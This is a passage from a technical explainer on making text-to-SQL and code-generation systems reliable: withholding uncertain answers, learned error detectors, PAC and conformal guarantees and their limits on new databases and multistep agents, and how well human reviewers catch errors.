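Here τ is the accuracy that answers must exceed to do more good than harm. With τ = 0.5, a wrong answer costs as much as a right one is worth. With τ = 0.8, it costs four times as much. Suppose that the system above would have got 16 of the 40 withheld answers right:

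| Policy | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Value at τ = 0.5 | Value at τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 70 | 30 | 100% | 30% | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Answer 60 questions | 54 | 6 | 60% | 10% | 0.24 | 0.06 |

At τ = 0.8, a system that is right 70% of the time is worse than one that never answers, which has a value of 0. Withholding the less certain answers makes the 70% system useful.

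To reduce its risk from 30% to 10%, a system must withhold at least (0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 22.2%, of all its answers, even if it withholds only wrong ones. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) credits Kotte with a proof that the same limit applies to any method whose guarantee makes no assumption about the distribution of questions. The system in the example withheld 40% because its confidence score was also low for 16 correct answers.

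Dave and colleagues list several sources for such a score: the model's stated confidence, agreement among several queries, the probabilities the model assigned to parts of the query, and signals from running the query. Asking the model is easiest but may not work best. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Ramachandran and Sarawagi, in which a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities worked better for SQL than asking the model to check itself.

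### Detectors trained on mistakes

A separate model can learn to recognize wrong queries. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Error Detection for Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing*, trained one in four steps:

1. Divide Spider's training databases into two halves.
2. Train a parser on each half and run it on the other, so that it makes the kinds of mistakes it would make on unfamiliar databases.
3. Keep the queries that run and label each one right or wrong by its result.
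4. Train the detector to predict the label from the question, the query and the grammatical structure of both.

They compared the detector with the parser's own probability for its query. The table gives the share of wrong queries that each method caught, and the share of its alarms that were justified:

| Parser | Caught by probability | Caught by detector | Justified alarms, probability | Justified alarms, detector |
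|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmBoP | 18.9% | 44.4% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| BRIDGE v2 | 50.4% | 58.7% | 60.9% | 69.5% |
| NatSQL | 36.1% | 68.1% | 67.3% | 68.5% |

NatSQL was right on about 70% of the queries that ran. As a rough estimate from the published rates, a system that withheld every query the detector flagged would answer about 71% of the questions, and about 13% of its answers would be wrong. If it used the parser's own probability to decide which queries to withhold, it would answer about 84%, and about 22% of its answers would be wrong.

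A detector trained on one parser's mistakes may miss another's. When trained on SmBoP's mistakes, the detector caught 59.5% of NatSQL's. When trained on BRIDGE v2's mistakes, it caught only 14.4% of SmBoP's, fewer than were caught using SmBoP's own probability. A company that replaces its model may need to retrain its detector.

The detector's input doesn't include the data, so it cannot account for a column that stores Greece as "GRE". In early trials, adding table and column names to the input made the detector less accurate. Its labels also depended only on results, a weakness it shares with LEVER.

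Even so, a detector is more selective than some earlier systems that asked about every uncertain phrase. Chen and colleagues point out that one of these, PIIA, asked the user something on 98% of Spider's development questions, although its parser was already right on 49% of them.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

A detector's measured risk is an average over past tests. Conformal methods can instead give a guarantee about future questions. They set a threshold using calibration questions, whose right answers are known, and allow for the chance that these questions were unusually easy. The guarantee can apply to single answers, with the system withholding those below the threshold, or to a set of answers that should contain the right one.

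Khakhar, Mell and Bastani (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code*, return a program with holes, which stands for every program that someone could make by filling them. In one example, the question required a count of car models made in the USA, but the parser left out the join to the table of models. Their method replaced the uncertain part:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM countries AS t1 JOIN ?? ON ?? WHERE t1.countryname = "usa"`

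The set includes the right query. If Z is the calibration set and S(x) the set of programs for question x, the guarantee is

Pr<sub>Z</sub>[ Pr(reference program ∈ S(x)) ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

With probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of calibration questions, the method's set of programs contains the reference program for at least a share 1 − ε of future questions. This is called a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. It holds if the calibration and future questions are drawn independently from the same distribution.

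The method chooses the smallest sets that miss at most k of the n calibration programs, where k is the largest number for which

Σ<sub>i=0..k</sub> C(n, i) ε<sup>i</sup>(1 − ε)<sup>n−i</sup> < δ

With 100 calibration questions, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the method may miss at most four. The limit is below 10% because the sample might be lucky. With fewer than 29 questions, the method cannot give this guarantee, because even a result with no misses could too easily be chance.

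The guarantee can require removing much of a program. With ε = 15%, the method removed about 45% of the code in SQL queries and 55% in Python programs. A programmer might still find the remainder useful, but a manager who wants a number gets no answer from a program with holes, just as if the system had withheld it.

Khakhar and colleagues also count only one program as correct, although many programs can do the same job. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) accept any program that passes the calibration tests. They guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the share of future sets with no correct program is at most α. On one set of short Python problems, their method removed up to 24.5% less code at the same level of risk.

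They also show what happens when some wrong programs count as correct during calibration. If the rate of such errors is at most ε, the limit on risk rises from α to

α + ε(1 − α)

If the stated risk limit is 10% and 10% of the labels are wrong, the true limit is 19%. Audits of BIRD have found that between about 10% and half of its reference answers are faulty, so a guarantee calibrated on its original references could greatly understate the risk. The formula does not apply directly to BIRD, because some of those faults cause right answers to be marked wrong.

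### New databases and long runs

None of these guarantees automatically extends to a new database. If a company calibrates its system on questions about sales and then connects the payroll database, the new questions come from a different distribution than the ones used for calibration. Suppose 5% of answers about sales and 40% of answers about payroll are wrong. If a fifth of future questions concern payroll, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40%, or 12%, and most of the wrong answers go to people asking about payroll.

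A guarantee could cover new databases if the calibration set were a random sample of databases from the same source as the new ones, but the number of databases would then matter more than the number of questions. The BIRD development set has more than 1,500 questions but only 11 databases. With one question from each database, a system with a true risk of 10% would get all 11 right 31% of the time, so even a perfect score could not establish with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 10%.

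For an agent that works in steps, it is safest to calibrate the whole run, from the question to the final answer. The guarantee then holds as long as future runs resemble the earlier ones in their questions, data, model and tools. An update to the model can break the guarantee. Users can also break it if they respond to a withheld answer by rewording the question until the system answers, because the answered questions are then no longer a fair sample.

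Calibrating each step separately gives a much weaker guarantee for the whole run. If each of 12 steps has a risk of at most 5%, the risk for the whole run is guaranteed only to be at most 60%. Guaranteeing 5% for the run would require a limit of about 0.4% per step. Even the 5% limit per step holds only if each step receives inputs like those in its calibration set. A join that was reliable on correct tables may be unreliable after an earlier step has dropped 184 rows.

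### What reviewers can see

The remaining option is to have someone check the work. Fakhoury and colleagues measured how well programmers do this. They gave 15 programmers three short Python tasks, each with five programs from GPT-3.5 or the benchmark, of which one was correct. The participants could run the code, and each used a different form of help for each task:

| Help | Right choice | Average time |
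|---|---|---|
| Five programs and nothing else | 40% | 328 seconds |
| Two tests to mark right or wrong first | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Two inputs for which to supply the right output first | 64% | 254 seconds |

Only the difference between the first two accuracy figures was statistically significant. Marking the tests also reduced participants' reported mental effort. Part of the gain came from having fewer programs to read, since correct answers about the tests removed one or two wrong programs. On one task, three of the four participants who chose a wrong program were given only the programs. One of them ran nothing, and the other two wrote their own tests but missed the bug.

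Participants found it easier to recognize a right output than to produce one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 accepted it. When participants had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3. The researchers point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the test had proposed it.

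These were programmers reviewing functions of a few lines, and they knew that most of the programs might be wrong. Someone who reads a finished report has less reason to be suspicious and often cannot read the code. What that person can catch also depends on what the agent shows. The table below works this out for some of the errors described earlier. It covers what is visible and is not a measurement of what reviewers notice:

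| Error | In the final answer | In intermediate tables | In the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| −999 for one of three taxi fares | an impossible average of −318.50 | the value itself | nothing |
| −999 for one of 1,000 fares | a plausible average of 22.98 | a minimum fare of −999 | nothing |
| Orders without a customer number match blank customer rows | perhaps a total that is too high | almost three times as many rows | what looks like an ordinary join |
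| SQL filter drops the customer with no plan | a plausible average of 100 | one row left, although only one of three was a trial | a condition that looks right |
| `>` instead of `≥` | a plausible median | 184 rows too few, for someone who knows the right count | a difference from the written plan |
| Revenue before refunds | a plausible total | perhaps the column's name | perhaps the column's name |

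The final answer reveals only the most extreme errors. Intermediate tables are better for spotting problems in the data, and the code is better for spotting a wrong comparison sign. To catch a wrong definition, the reviewer has to know which definition the company uses.

A plain-language account of the steps would help people who can't read code, but it can hide the same errors. "Excluded trial customers" fairly describes both the SQL query that returned 100 and the pandas line that returned 80. A summary with counts, such as "Kept 1 of 3 customers: removed 1 trial and 1 with no plan", shows the manager what to question. The agent's software can take these counts from the execution record, so that they describe what the code did rather than what it was meant to do.

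Interactive synthesis assumes that people can recognize what they want even if their request left it out. That probably holds for agents, since students usually chose the right description of a table transformation, and agents recovered most of their lost score after one truthful answer. The statistical guarantees assume that future questions resemble past ones, which fails when an agent is used on a new database. Interactive synthesis also assumes that the candidates are complete programs, so the system can ask before anything depends on the answer. An agent that works in steps may find out too late that it needs to ask. For example, it might remove all refunded orders while cleaning the data at step two, then ask at step eight whether to rank customers by sales before or after refunds. If the manager says "before", the agent has to go back to the original table.
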